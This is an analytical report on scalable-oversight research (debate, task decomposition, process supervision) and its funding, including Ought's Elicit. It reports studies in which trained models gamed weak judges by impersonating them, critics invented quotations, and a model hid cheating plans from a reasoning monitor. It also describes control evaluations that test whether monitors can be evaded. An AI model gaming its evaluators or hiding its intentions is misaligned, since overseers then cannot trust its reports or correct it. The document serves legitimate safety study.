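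Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and an overseer beats an equally able opponent 99% of the time. Across a gap of 1,200 points, a single overseer would succeed only 9% of the time, and a chain of seven about 83%. If the overseer instead wins only half its games against an equal opponent, a chain does worse than a single overseer. Across a gap of 400 points, one overseer would succeed 9% of the time and a chain of two only 6%. Adding steps therefore helps only if the method already gives the overseer an advantage over an equal opponent.

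The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but if the first model in the chain approves a dishonest successor, that successor will judge everything that comes later.

### Training against the judge

In the experiments so far, researchers have prompted models to deceive or criticise. Training is a harder test because it gives a model thousands of chances to learn what works on the judge. When a model learns to earn reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well, researchers call it reward hacking.

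Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge. The judge didn't change during training. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and its verdict was the reward. In the debate version, the model being trained also criticised each solution before the judge voted on it eight times. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, for example, the model received a reward of 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the criticism. A third version based the reward on the true answers, to show what a perfect judge could achieve.

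| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the true answers. This share is uncertain because the figure for true answers comes from a single training run. The share would be 57% if that figure were one point lower and 37% if it were one point higher. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.9% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

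The bigger difference came after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, those tricks didn't become widespread, and accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps. This matters in practice because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

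Some of that stability may have come from slower training. To keep the two roles balanced, the researchers made each model update a quarter the size of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. A baseline with equally small updates would show how much of the delay was due to the critic. Slower training is less likely to explain the higher peak.

Debate training created a new problem because the critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

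In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model through debate on easier maths problems, with a small Llama model as the judge. Its solutions improved more than with consultancy training, but less than with training on the true answers. The critic also learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic agreed that a solution was right, then attacked it in the final turn, when nobody could reply. With a stronger judge, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy.

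Each method was run only once, and the researchers had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. Still, the result shows that a model's answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse. That may be acceptable if a developer only wants better answers, but not if people plan to rely on the verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues found similar behaviour when they weakened their judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting the verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic made up quotations from the solution and claimed that its author had misread the problem. When the author could reply, accuracy with the weakened judge rose almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. Software could easily catch the invented quotations, as it does in the reading experiments, but not an invented flaw in the reasoning.

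In a separate experiment, a critic rewarded for being correct learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When it was rewarded instead for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. Even an honest critic that knows the answer may struggle to get a weak judge to accept it.

The researchers also told models to give wrong answers or mislead the judge, and training mostly overrode the instruction to give wrong answers. But a prompt is a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

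An early test of prover-estimator debate, the method designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, was discouraging. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained models to play it on long reading tasks with checkable answers, and they report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### People and models judging together

People will eventually have to do some of the judging, or at least check the models that do. Xu and colleagues tested whether people and GPT-5-mini judge better together than either does alone. They recruited more than 420 people online, without selecting for expertise, and compared results on 952 test questions about science, facts, long documents and deception.

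GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer among the people who answered each question was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of combining them chose between their answers using each side's confidence, and was right 69.3% of the time. That is about four more questions out of 952 than GPT-5-mini alone, and the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a difference that small.

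People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have given about 78% accuracy. The difficulty was knowing when to trust people over the model. On questions about deception, the model's confidence predicted whether its answer was right no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on questions where the model was unsure. In one, people saw the model's two likeliest answers with short explanations. The other was the splitting into subtasks described earlier, with the model combining all the answers into a final one. Converting the published percentages into counts gives these results:

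| Correct by majority vote | Deception (17 questions) | Other topics (105) | All (122) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 9 | 34 | 43 |
| People shown two answers | 13 | 34 | 47 |
| People given subtasks | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 14 | 32 | 46 |

Xu and colleagues describe the effect of subtasks on deception questions as a change of zero points, but their detailed results list an accuracy of zero. The questions were multiple-choice, so even guessing should have got some right. Irrelevant subtasks would explain the zero accuracy. For a conversation about gardening, the model wrote subtasks about gardening, which provided nothing useful for the final answer.

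On the other topics, losses nearly cancelled out the gains in reading and factual searches. The score on hard science questions fell from six to one out of twelve. With so few questions, none of these differences is reliable except perhaps the complete failure on deception.

Showing people the model's answers raised individual accuracy by 17 points when the model was right but by only 5 when it was wrong, a gain that could easily be chance. People were mostly copying good suggestions, whereas an overseer needs to catch bad ones. Subtasks might avoid this problem if people answered them without seeing the model's answers, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they did.

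### Division, competition or extra computation

A judge might do better after a debate for at least three reasons. The debate might divide the problem into parts that are easier to check. Competition might expose mistakes that an adviser would hide. Or the extra computation might help regardless of how it is used, as when several copies of a model vote on an answer. Only the first reason would directly support factored cognition.

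There is little sign that dividing questions into smaller parts produced these gains. The debates lasted a few turns at most, and none followed a claim down through many levels to a small fact, as the theory describes. Elasky and colleagues got the same results when they kept only the opening statements, and the judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A reply did help Kenton's weakened judge, which suggests that more turns are useful when a judge can't do much checking itself, but that experiment didn't test a deep tree of claims either.

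Kenton and colleagues did try division without a critic, by having the model write its solution in short, numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked below the baseline and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format interfered with the model's maths. One judge still read all the steps, so this result doesn't count against giving each step to a separate judge. Still, both direct tests of dividing the work without an opponent, this one and the subtasks in Xu and colleagues' study, gave disappointing results.

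Extra computation is a more plausible explanation for the gains in some settings. Kenton and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models that discussed reasoning problems did no better than a majority vote among the same number of answers. Elasky and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the critic with a second adviser. In the successful code pair, the second adviser raised the judge's score by about 2 points, which could be chance, while the critic raised it by 7 or 14. In the pair with the smallest judge, the second adviser lowered the score by almost 6 points. So more computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain on code. Elasky and colleagues haven't run the same test on the logic puzzles, where the gains were largest.

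The role of competition depends on whether the models are being trained. Elasky's critics helped without being trained to win, so an independent second opinion was enough. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models write up to 20 responses and keep the most successful one. When a model selected its solution only for the judge's approval, its accuracy fell. Adding a critic prevented this, but also selecting the critic's most successful criticism brought no significant further gain. The test used only ten programming questions, so it could have missed a real effect.

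Competition seems to matter more during training. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues used critics that didn't learn alongside the model, and the results were no better than with the judge alone. Those critics also provided a second opinion and used extra computation, so neither seems to explain why a critic that keeps learning helps. This is the best evidence so far that competition itself helps, though the researchers report it only briefly.

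A single study could compare all three explanations fairly by giving the same judge the same amount of extra computation in the form of more votes, a second adviser, a critic, or subquestions answered separately. If the subquestions did no better than the votes, a funder would have little reason to fund research on dividing questions in particular.

### Questions without an answer key

Every debate experiment described here used questions with known answers, mostly in maths, code, logic or reading. Elasky and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues hope their results will carry over to research plans and other work that is hard to mark, but both say nobody has shown this. Wargames comes closest of these studies because it has no answer key. But another language model decided who won, so the result depends on that model's judgment, and a role-played escape may have little to do with a real one.

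Kenton and colleagues expect such tasks to be harder for judges, who may find it much more difficult to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. Researchers could start with questions that are eventually answered, such as whether a published finding will hold up when another laboratory repeats the experiment. The judge and debaters would see only the original study, and researchers would score the judge's answer against the later result. The evidence would be scattered and open to interpretation, as in most of the work that people will need to oversee, but the researchers would still find out who was right.

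## Elicit: from safety research to a commercial product

Between 2021 and 2023, Ought built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find papers and report what they say. Scientists reviewing the research on a question have no answer key to check the results against. Ought then sold Elicit to a new company that could raise money from investors. Elicit's history bears on two premises of the case for funding: that developers will accept the drawbacks of dividing work into steps people can check, and that grants pay for something companies wouldn't.

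### From experiments to a product

Ought's work on literature reviews grew out of its work on forecasting. After its experiments with people, it built Ergo, a software library for combining people's forecasts with those of models. Stuhlmüller recalls in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies* that for many questions the bottleneck was forecasters' research and reasoning rather than software, so Ought turned to improving those. According to Ought's *Elicit: Language Models as Research Assistants* (2022), around 30% of the researchers who signed up for early versions of Elicit said they most wanted help with literature reviews, far more than named any other need.

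Ought saw the product as a continuation of its research. Language models could now do the small tasks that Ought had once given to volunteers, and building a real application kept Ought's assumptions closer to how people would use such a system.

In 2022, a literature review in Elicit had about ten subtasks. One ranked papers by how likely they were to answer the user's question, and another wrote a one-sentence answer based on each abstract. Others picked out randomised trials, extracted details such as the sample and the outcome measured, and searched later papers for criticism of a study's methods. According to an OECD chapter, users could also select relevant papers and have Elicit find more by looking through the papers these cited and the papers that cited them.

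Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users in April 2022 and about 10,000 by August. It reported more than 200,000 monthly users in September 2023, when it announced its first investment as an independent company. The new company is a public benefit corporation, which can make a profit but is also legally committed to a public purpose.

Ought (2023) says that three directors with no conflicts of interest in the new company (Owain Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt) decided to sell it Elicit's intellectual property. They took advice from lawyers and an independent valuer. Most of Ought's staff moved to the company. Ought kept a stake in it and expected to do very little for a few years, though it might resume work if Elicit made a profit.

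Elicit raised $9 million from investors including the venture capital fund Fifty Years and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Elicit finds papers, extracts information from them and organises it. The version launched alongside the investment can also collect concepts across papers, so a user can ask for all the effects of creatine or all the datasets used to study logical reasoning.

### The Future Fund's $5 million

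By July 2022, four philanthropic funders had awarded Ought about $9 million, roughly what Elicit's investors later put in.

| Funder | Total awarded |
|---|---|
| Future Fund | $5 million |
| Open Philanthropy (2018 to 2020) | $3.1 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | nearly $800,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $60,000 |

The Future Fund gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It made its grant for work on Elicit in July 2022, on the grounds that the work would help people supervise AI systems. FTX collapsed that November.

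Ought probably received the money. Its income rose from $0.8 million in the year ending February 2022 to $5.06 million the following year, which is hard to explain without the grant. Siviq dates the tax return for that second year to January 2024, and by then Ought would have known if the money wasn't coming.

It is less clear whether Ought kept the FTX money. According to ProPublica, Ought had an income of $2.16 million and spent $2.41 million in the year to February 2024, a shortfall of $0.25 million, but its net assets fell by about $3.75 million, to $1.96 million. The other $3.5 million could be a repayment to the FTX bankruptcy estate, a transfer to Elicit, or a change in the value of something Ought owned. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, did return its FTX grant, minus legal and administrative expenses. ARC's *Funding from FTX* calls this a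 fairly easy decision because the organisation hadn't spent most of the money and had other supporters.

The FTX episode makes Open Philanthropy's later grants look more useful than they did in 2020, when they mostly added to Ought's reserves. If the income for the year to February 2023 included the whole $5 million, then without that money Ought would have ended the year with $0.7 million, less than three months' spending. If it had also lacked Open Philanthropy's two later grants, it would have run out of money during the year unless it had cut spending or found other donors.

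### Supervising steps or results

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Ought published in April 2022, sets out the founders' argument that Elicit was also safety research. In a process-based system, people understand how the task divides into steps and supervise each step directly. Developers train an outcome-based system "end to end" to improve the final result. Engineers had process-based reasons to expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work. They understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, so they didn't need to have seen many similar telescopes succeed.

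Ought uses the example of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. A process-based system might:

1. clarify which supplement and which benefits the person has in mind
2. search for papers
3. check whether each study addresses the question, involved similar people, was a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and has an acceptable risk of bias
4. discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest, or broaden the question and search again if none are left

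People can train a separate model for each of these steps, using examples of that step. A nutritionist who disagrees with the answer can look for a study that shouldn't have passed.

An outcome-based system would be a single model that goes straight from question to answer. Its developer might train it on users' ratings, since finding out whether the supplements worked would take months. But users can't easily tell whether the answer is right, and may prefer a confident "yes" to "the good trials are too small to be conclusive". Training would then make the model's answers sound more confident, whatever the evidence.

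A developer could also build a mixed system by keeping the four steps but training the search step to use whichever queries lead to the highest-rated answers. That step would still look like a search, but it might learn to find the studies that people like to hear about. Ought makes a similar point about MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has a component that looks like a model of the world. Because training adjusts all the components together to earn reward, that component needn't represent the game in a way people could interpret.

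Ought claims that supervising the process has two advantages. In the short term, it lets people use AI for long-range forecasts, policy and other work where results arrive too late to train on. In the long term, it avoids giving a powerful system a final score to game. Ought calls this "safety by construction", which is too strong because a model can also learn to game the ratings for a single step, and sound steps can still add up to a wrong answer. A more plausible claim is that mistakes and tricks are easier to spot in a short step with a clear purpose.

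None of this helps if developers don't use process-based systems, a problem Ought acknowledged. It wrote that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any one measure. In image recognition and language processing, end-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones, and Ought expected such changes to be hard to reverse. It hoped people would want process-based systems for high-stakes uses if early advanced AI caused trouble, but they could switch only if someone had already made those systems good enough.

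Ought also suggested that an advanced process-based system might keep itself that way, because one part could reject any change that made the others harder to understand. A commenter asked why a company would include such a part when it could get better results without it, and thought reuse was a more realistic reason to keep systems modular. The maker of a robotic arm, for example, can connect a general vision network to a general control network much more cheaply than training one network to do everything. This keeps the system modular, but it doesn't make either network easier to understand.

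### What the steps cost to build

To add a subtask to Elicit in 2022, Ought's staff had to work out what data it needed, write model answers, pay contractors to produce training examples and rate the results, and then improve the contractors' instructions. Ought thought its approach could compete with end-to-end training only if setting up a new workflow took almost no effort.

Even generating one-sentence summaries of abstracts took Ought several months. When Ought gave GPT-3 a few examples to follow, the summaries were often irrelevant and sometimes made up. Training the model on more examples made the summaries more relevant, but at first it also made things up more often. After several rounds of training on better data, about 10% of the summaries still misrepresented the paper, a rate Ought called "obviously still unacceptable". If the errors were independent, a review of 20 papers would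 have had a 12% chance of containing no such errors.

Current models can probably do most of these subtasks without special training, which removes much of the cost. But the same progress makes it easier for one model to write the whole review, so the extra steps in the process-based system still need a justification.

Elicit's popularity isn't evidence of which approach works better, because people may like it for saving time or having a convenient interface. Ought considered comparing reviews written with Elicit to experts' reviews, and running a randomised trial of Elicit. Those studies would have measured whether Elicit was useful, but testing Ought's argument would also require comparing Elicit with an end-to-end system trained on finished reviews. Ought's plans for 2022 also included a more direct piece of safety research, a prototype of debate about scientific claims.

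### Process supervision after 2023

Early results suggested that checking a model's steps might barely reduce its performance, or even improve it. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato, whose ideas Ought credits, and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding correct steps with rewarding correct final answers on school maths problems. Rewarding final answers produced about as many right answers with less labelling, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning.

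Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI got a more encouraging result in 2023. They trained one evaluator on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps and another on whether final answers were correct. A model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style maths problems, and each evaluator picked the solution it rated highest. The evaluator trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two evaluators were trained on different data, but smaller, more controlled experiments also favoured training on steps. Lightman and colleagues wrote that this method, called process supervision, had a "negative alignment tax" in maths, meaning that the safer method also performed better.

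This was a narrower kind of process supervision than Ought had in mind. One model still wrote each solution, rather than separate components handling the steps. A correct written step also doesn't show that the model relied on it.

Developers then found a cheaper way to improve reasoning. They let a model write at length before answering and reward it when a program confirms that the final answer is right. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training, with a small extra reward for using the right format, had raised a model's accuracy on a difficult US maths exam from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, but reported abandoning this for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to check, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are expensive. Finally, the model being trained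 learns to exploit the model that scores its steps.

Supervising written reasoning can even backfire. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning showed that it planned to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its plans, so its reasoning became less faithful.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning that it is harder to detect misbehaviour by reading what the model writes before it answers. Ought had worried about a future like this. But reasoning could become harder to monitor for several reasons, so OpenAI's statement alone doesn't show that outcome-based training was the cause.

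So far, the premise that developers will accept the burden of supervising a model's steps has held up poorly on tasks where a program can check the result. Ought's claim about long-range forecasts and policy is still open, because those tasks don't quickly produce results that training could reward. However, a model trained on maths and code may also be good at policy, and developers may then use it for policy without anyone having supervised its steps.

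### Dividing only the evaluation

A developer who trains a model end to end can still divide the work of judging its output. DeepSeek gave up on rewarding steps during training, but found that a model that scores steps was good at ranking finished answers. A company could, for example, train a coding model on automatic tests, then have separate reviewers check the security-critical parts of its work before release. That might delay the release by a few days, but it wouldn't make the model less capable, so the company has less reason to refuse.

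The advantage shrinks if the company uses the reviewers' verdicts as a reward. It then needs a huge number of verdicts, so cost matters again, and the model can learn what the reviewers miss. A pressure similar to the one Ought described may also arise in evaluation if a single judge trained end to end proves more accurate than a team of reviewers who each see a small part.

Less readable reasoning is a smaller problem for debate than it might seem, because the judge checks the claims a model makes in defence of its answer, and these can be correct even if the model reached the answer some other way. But people who rely only on such claims have no other evidence about what the model is trying to do. If developers can no longer learn much from a model's reasoning, good evaluation becomes more important, but they have less evidence for checking whether their evaluations are right.

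### Whether better decomposition speeds up AI

A method that helps people solve hard problems with AI also makes AI more useful, including for building more powerful AI. When Ought summarised its plans in April 2022, a reader asked whether Elicit might speed up AI capabilities research more than safety research. Stuhlmüller expected Elicit to reduce risk overall, because it would lead to more and better thinking about risk and move the field towards a safer way of building systems. He argued that if Elicit was useful enough to have a large effect on capabilities, it should also be very useful for safety.

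But equal benefits might still leave the world worse off. Suppose Elicit makes safety and capabilities research both 10% faster. Safety researchers would still get as much done before each advance in capabilities, but governments would have less time to pass laws or negotiate treaties.

Elicit may also have benefited general machine learning more than alignment. One user found it far more useful for the former, because much alignment research is on forums that Elicit didn't seem to cover. Stuhlmüller acknowledged that Ought was not yet supporting safety research very well and said it was moving in that direction. He also promised to change plans if the downsides turned out to outweigh the benefits.

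Yonatan Cale, a developer who questioned Ought publicly that August, was more worried about the method. He asked whether an AI that can plan its way through vague, complicated problems was exactly what people should fear. Stuhlmüller replied that the danger comes from AI that has this ability but that nobody knows how to direct. Ought was trying to build such systems from small models without training them together towards one final score. Stuhlmüller thought small models were less likely to scheme unnoticed, and that narrow tasks made it easier to give feedback and look for failures.

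Cale wasn't fully satisfied, because high-quality reasoning seemed to him almost the most general ability anyone could aim for, and someone could use it to design military robots. Stuhlmüller thought that such a person would find tools built for that purpose more useful, and that Ought could monitor Elicit and restrict how people used it. This is a reasonable answer for a product that runs on a company's own servers, but nobody can restrict a published method this way.

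Cale was right that dividing tasks can make AI more capable, and recursive language models are one example. But Zhang and colleagues developed them to handle long inputs, and others will keep working on such methods whether or not safety funders pay for it, so one more grant probably adds little to capabilities. Research on evaluation can also increase capabilities. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, for example, also produced a model that was better at maths. But that improvement came from better checking, which makes it preferable to extra ability alone.

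### Whether companies would pay anyway

If checkable steps make a better product, companies have their own reasons to develop them. Elicit supports this objection, since one investment round raised about as much as four philanthropic funders had awarded over several years. But those investors were backing a working product that Ought had built with grants. It seems unlikely that a venture capital fund in 2018 would have paid for research in which people answered SAT questions in 90-second turns.

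Ought wanted companies to take over developing its safer approach to AI. One team member hoped Elicit would show that such an approach could also be competitive, so that others would adopt it out of self-interest. The case for grants is therefore strongest when the safer approach is nearly competitive. Companies will develop it themselves if it is already better, and they won't use it if it is much worse, however much a philanthropist spends.

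The reader who had asked about capabilities also wondered whether Ought should care less about commercial success and more about designing safe systems. Stuhlmüller answered that Ought, as a non-profit, had no obligation to sell anything and would pursue commercial success only as far as it helped people reason in line with their values. Less than eighteen months later, most of the staff worked for Elicit, a company with investors. Elicit's legal form lets it put its mission ahead of some profit, but it still needs customers. If a single model trained end to end wrote better reviews at a lower price, Elicit would find it hard to keep dividing the work into separate steps for the sake of safety.

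Customers also care about only some of what a safety researcher would want to know. They will notice if a summary gets a paper wrong, so Elicit has a good reason to reduce those errors. Few will ask whether a model could make the overall conclusion false by leaving out certain papers, even though every summary is accurate. A company has little to gain from testing for this, and less from publishing the result if the model can do it.

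## How a funder can compare this research with alternatives

Safety research that companies have little reason to do needs other funders. In 2018, Open Philanthropy could reasonably call work on amplification neglected. Governments, AI companies and several other philanthropists now fund research on overseeing AI systems, and a funder with $2 million has many more ways to spend it than in 2018.

### Who pays now

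The programme closest to this research is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. It started in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million (about $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101, helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60.

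About one application in thirteen succeeded, but many of the rejected ones may have been weak. The 41 projects that reached the shortlist but weren't funded are better evidence of whether good research is short of money, because AISI had already judged them on relevance, feasibility and the strength of the team. At the average grant of £450,000, funding them all would cost about £18 million. A philanthropist interested in oversight could ask AISI which of the 41 are about it and, with the applicants' permission, read the reviews.

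Many of the questions the Alignment Project wants answered are about scalable oversight and debate. Its organisers warn readers not to treat this emphasis as a ranking, because the amount of detail on each topic mostly reflects what their own teams and collaborators have worked on. The warning is apt because AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, co-invented debate. The list shows which questions about debate are open, but not whether AISI thinks a pound spent on debate does more good than a pound spent elsewhere, or how much of the £27 million went to debate. Only one of the three grants AISI describes in its announcement resembles debate. It funds the non-profit LawZero to build a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

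In February 2026, the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second funding round that summer, and AISI's *Our priority research areas* said in March that one was expected then. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. The August statement is the better guide because it is newer. A good project on debate is therefore somewhat more likely to go unfunded this year, depending on how large those other grants are and what they cover.

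Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through a single call in early 2025. *A Call for AI Safety Research* lists 21 research areas and marks eight as favourites. None is about decomposition itself. Debate appears under one of the favourites, control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if the AI systems they constrain tried to defeat them. Another area covers models that trick human raters into giving them high scores, which is the problem debate is meant to solve.

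The idea in the call that most resembles Ought's process-based systems is to replace parts of a model's internal computation with questions in ordinary language. Open Philanthropy listed this under "more transparent architectures" and said it would set a high bar for such proposals. But it said its list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew well and was not an objective ranking. Decomposition could therefore be missing from the list because the evaluators thought little of it or because none of them had worked on it.

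*The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) is more explicit, naming both task decomposition and debate among the oversight methods that Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to study. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, says most of the work so far has been theoretical, and that models are now good enough for experiments showing when these methods succeed and when they fail. Its questions include which methods still work when several evaluators make the same mistake, and which problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Both questions arise from the difficulties with voting and with debate. The foundation offered grants of up to $1 million and of $1 million to $5 million, lasting one to three years, with applications due in May 2026.

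Since its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy has become Coefficient Giving and grown a great deal. In 2024 it spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In 2025 its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for fellows who will help write the team's future calls. The two figures probably cover different sets of grants, but differences in definition can't plausibly explain a twelvefold gap.

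Coefficient Giving later called for work much like Ought's. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning sought ways for AI to help people reason with more structure. The call closed in February 2026, and later that month Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund behind it and would support fewer projects than planned.

The anonymous *AI safety funder bulletin* gives rough totals for AI safety as a whole:

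| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Many of these figures are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. With the smaller funders included, the total rises from roughly $550 million to about $1.8 billion. Even if the second figure is too high by half, a promising safety project now has a much better chance of finding a funder than Ought had in 2018.

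AI companies also pay for oversight research directly. Google DeepMind has a team for it, and Anthropic has one working on "scalable alignment". The AI Safety Fund has also supported outside work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, including one for overseeing networks of AI agents.

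The word "neglected" now applies to only some of this research. AISI, the Australian government and Coefficient Giving support work on the theory of debate, and Google DeepMind has run the largest training experiments described here. Tests of whether a dishonest model can divide a task misleadingly have no obvious sponsor. A general grant for "scalable oversight" may therefore pay for work that would have happened anyway, but a grant for those tests probably would not.

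### What else the money could buy

Four alternatives compete most directly for the same money. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work full-time on several of them. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of the field, so some of the estimates are wide ranges.

| Research area | Risk it addresses | How soon it could help | What success would look like | Full-time staff |
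|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition and debate | People approve flawed or deceptive work that they can't check | Simple critics now, deep trees of claims perhaps years away | Judges approve fewer wrong answers, even from a model trying to fool them | 2–20 on the related problem of weak models supervising strong ones |
| Interpretability | A model has goals that don't show in its answers | Simple detectors now, full understanding much later if ever | Researchers find a planted goal that they would miss by questioning the model | 30–60 on practical uses, 50–100 on detecting concepts inside models |
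| Evaluations | A developer releases a model without knowing what it can do or is inclined to do | Now | Test results predict how the model behaves after release | No comparable estimate |
| Containment and monitoring | A model attempts something harmful despite its training | Now, for current and slightly stronger models | A skilled team playing the model can't get a harmful action past the safeguards | 5–50 on containment, 10–100 on reading models' reasoning |
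| Governance | Companies or countries neglect safety in order to get ahead | Anywhere from months to decades | Developers do something safer that they would not have done without the rule | Outside Arb's review |

*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, could help where debate is weakest, because reading a model's goals from its internal activity would give researchers evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says. But they may not be able to do this. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that people had found few cases in which interpretability beat methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. That year Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for one of the field's most popular techniques and gave the technique lower priority. The field has many backers, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt Sciences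 has run a separate call for proposals, described in *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*. An extra grant for interpretability would therefore add to a lot of existing funding, though a few specialised topics may still lack it.

*Evaluations* produce results soonest. A good test of whether a model can, for example, find security holes is useful to its developer the same month. But an evaluation only measures a problem, and someone still has to act on it. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Schmidt Sciences wants evaluations that still work when developers or models have a reason to do well on them, and Open Philanthropy ran a separate call to improve capability tests. Companies need such tests for their own release decisions, so philanthropy adds the most where a company would rather not know the answer or where outsiders need to check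 its claims.

Evaluation research and oversight research overlap more than they appear to in the table. Scoring a model's answers to a long policy question is an evaluation that requires a judge who can tell good answers from bad. If debate made judges better at this, it would also improve many evaluations.

*Containment and monitoring*, which the field calls AI control, is designed for models that may be working against their developers. Researchers limit what the model can do and watch for signs of sabotage, for example by having a trusted but weaker model review its actions. This can help before anyone knows how to give a model good goals. Redwood Research, AISI and the leading companies all work on it. Its main weakness is that the safeguards may fail as models get better at recognising tests or cooperating with each other unnoticed. Monitoring models' written reasoning also works only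 if that reasoning stays readable, and OpenAI has already reported a decline in readability with GPT-6 Astra.

Control evaluations are also a good way to test debate. In a control evaluation, one team designs a procedure for getting useful work out of untrusted models. A second team decides how those models behave and tries to get something harmful through without being caught. In the guide published with its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy suggests testing existing debate and critique methods this way. To test decomposition, the second team would control the model that splits up the work and could try misleading divisions like the one that hid the back door in the software review. Most published experiments on debate have been easier tests than this, because the models were trying to win an argument or simply to be helpful.

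*Governance* covers laws, standards, treaties and the people who write and enforce them. Of the four, only governance directly affects whether developers use a safety method that has drawbacks for them. Coefficient Giving invited proposals until January 2026, according to the listing *Request for Proposals*. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support restrictions such as liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches. Success is hard to measure because companies may not change their behaviour when a law passes, or may change it for other reasons.

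Governance can also change the value of technical research. If a government required developers to show that people can reliably check an AI system's security-critical code, developers would have a reason to adopt a slow, divided review that they would otherwise skip. But the government could only write such a rule if someone had shown that the review works. A funder should value oversight research more if they expect rules of this kind, because without them developers may ignore even a method that works.

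### Two grants of equal cost

A simple calculation helps show where two people disagree about a grant. Suppose a funder can spend $2 million on either decomposition research or an alternative, such as a monitoring tool, and that each would do the same amount of good if it succeeded. The probabilities below are invented, and each is conditional on the events in the rows above it.

| | Decomposition | Alternative |
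|---|---|---|
| The method works | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| It is ready in time | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Developers adopt it | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| It would not have happened without this grant | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| All four | 0.012 | 0.021 |

Funding the alternative has a 2.1% chance of making the difference, compared with 1.2% for funding factored-cognition research. The alternative is much more likely to work, but its advantage is reduced because someone else would probably have paid for it.

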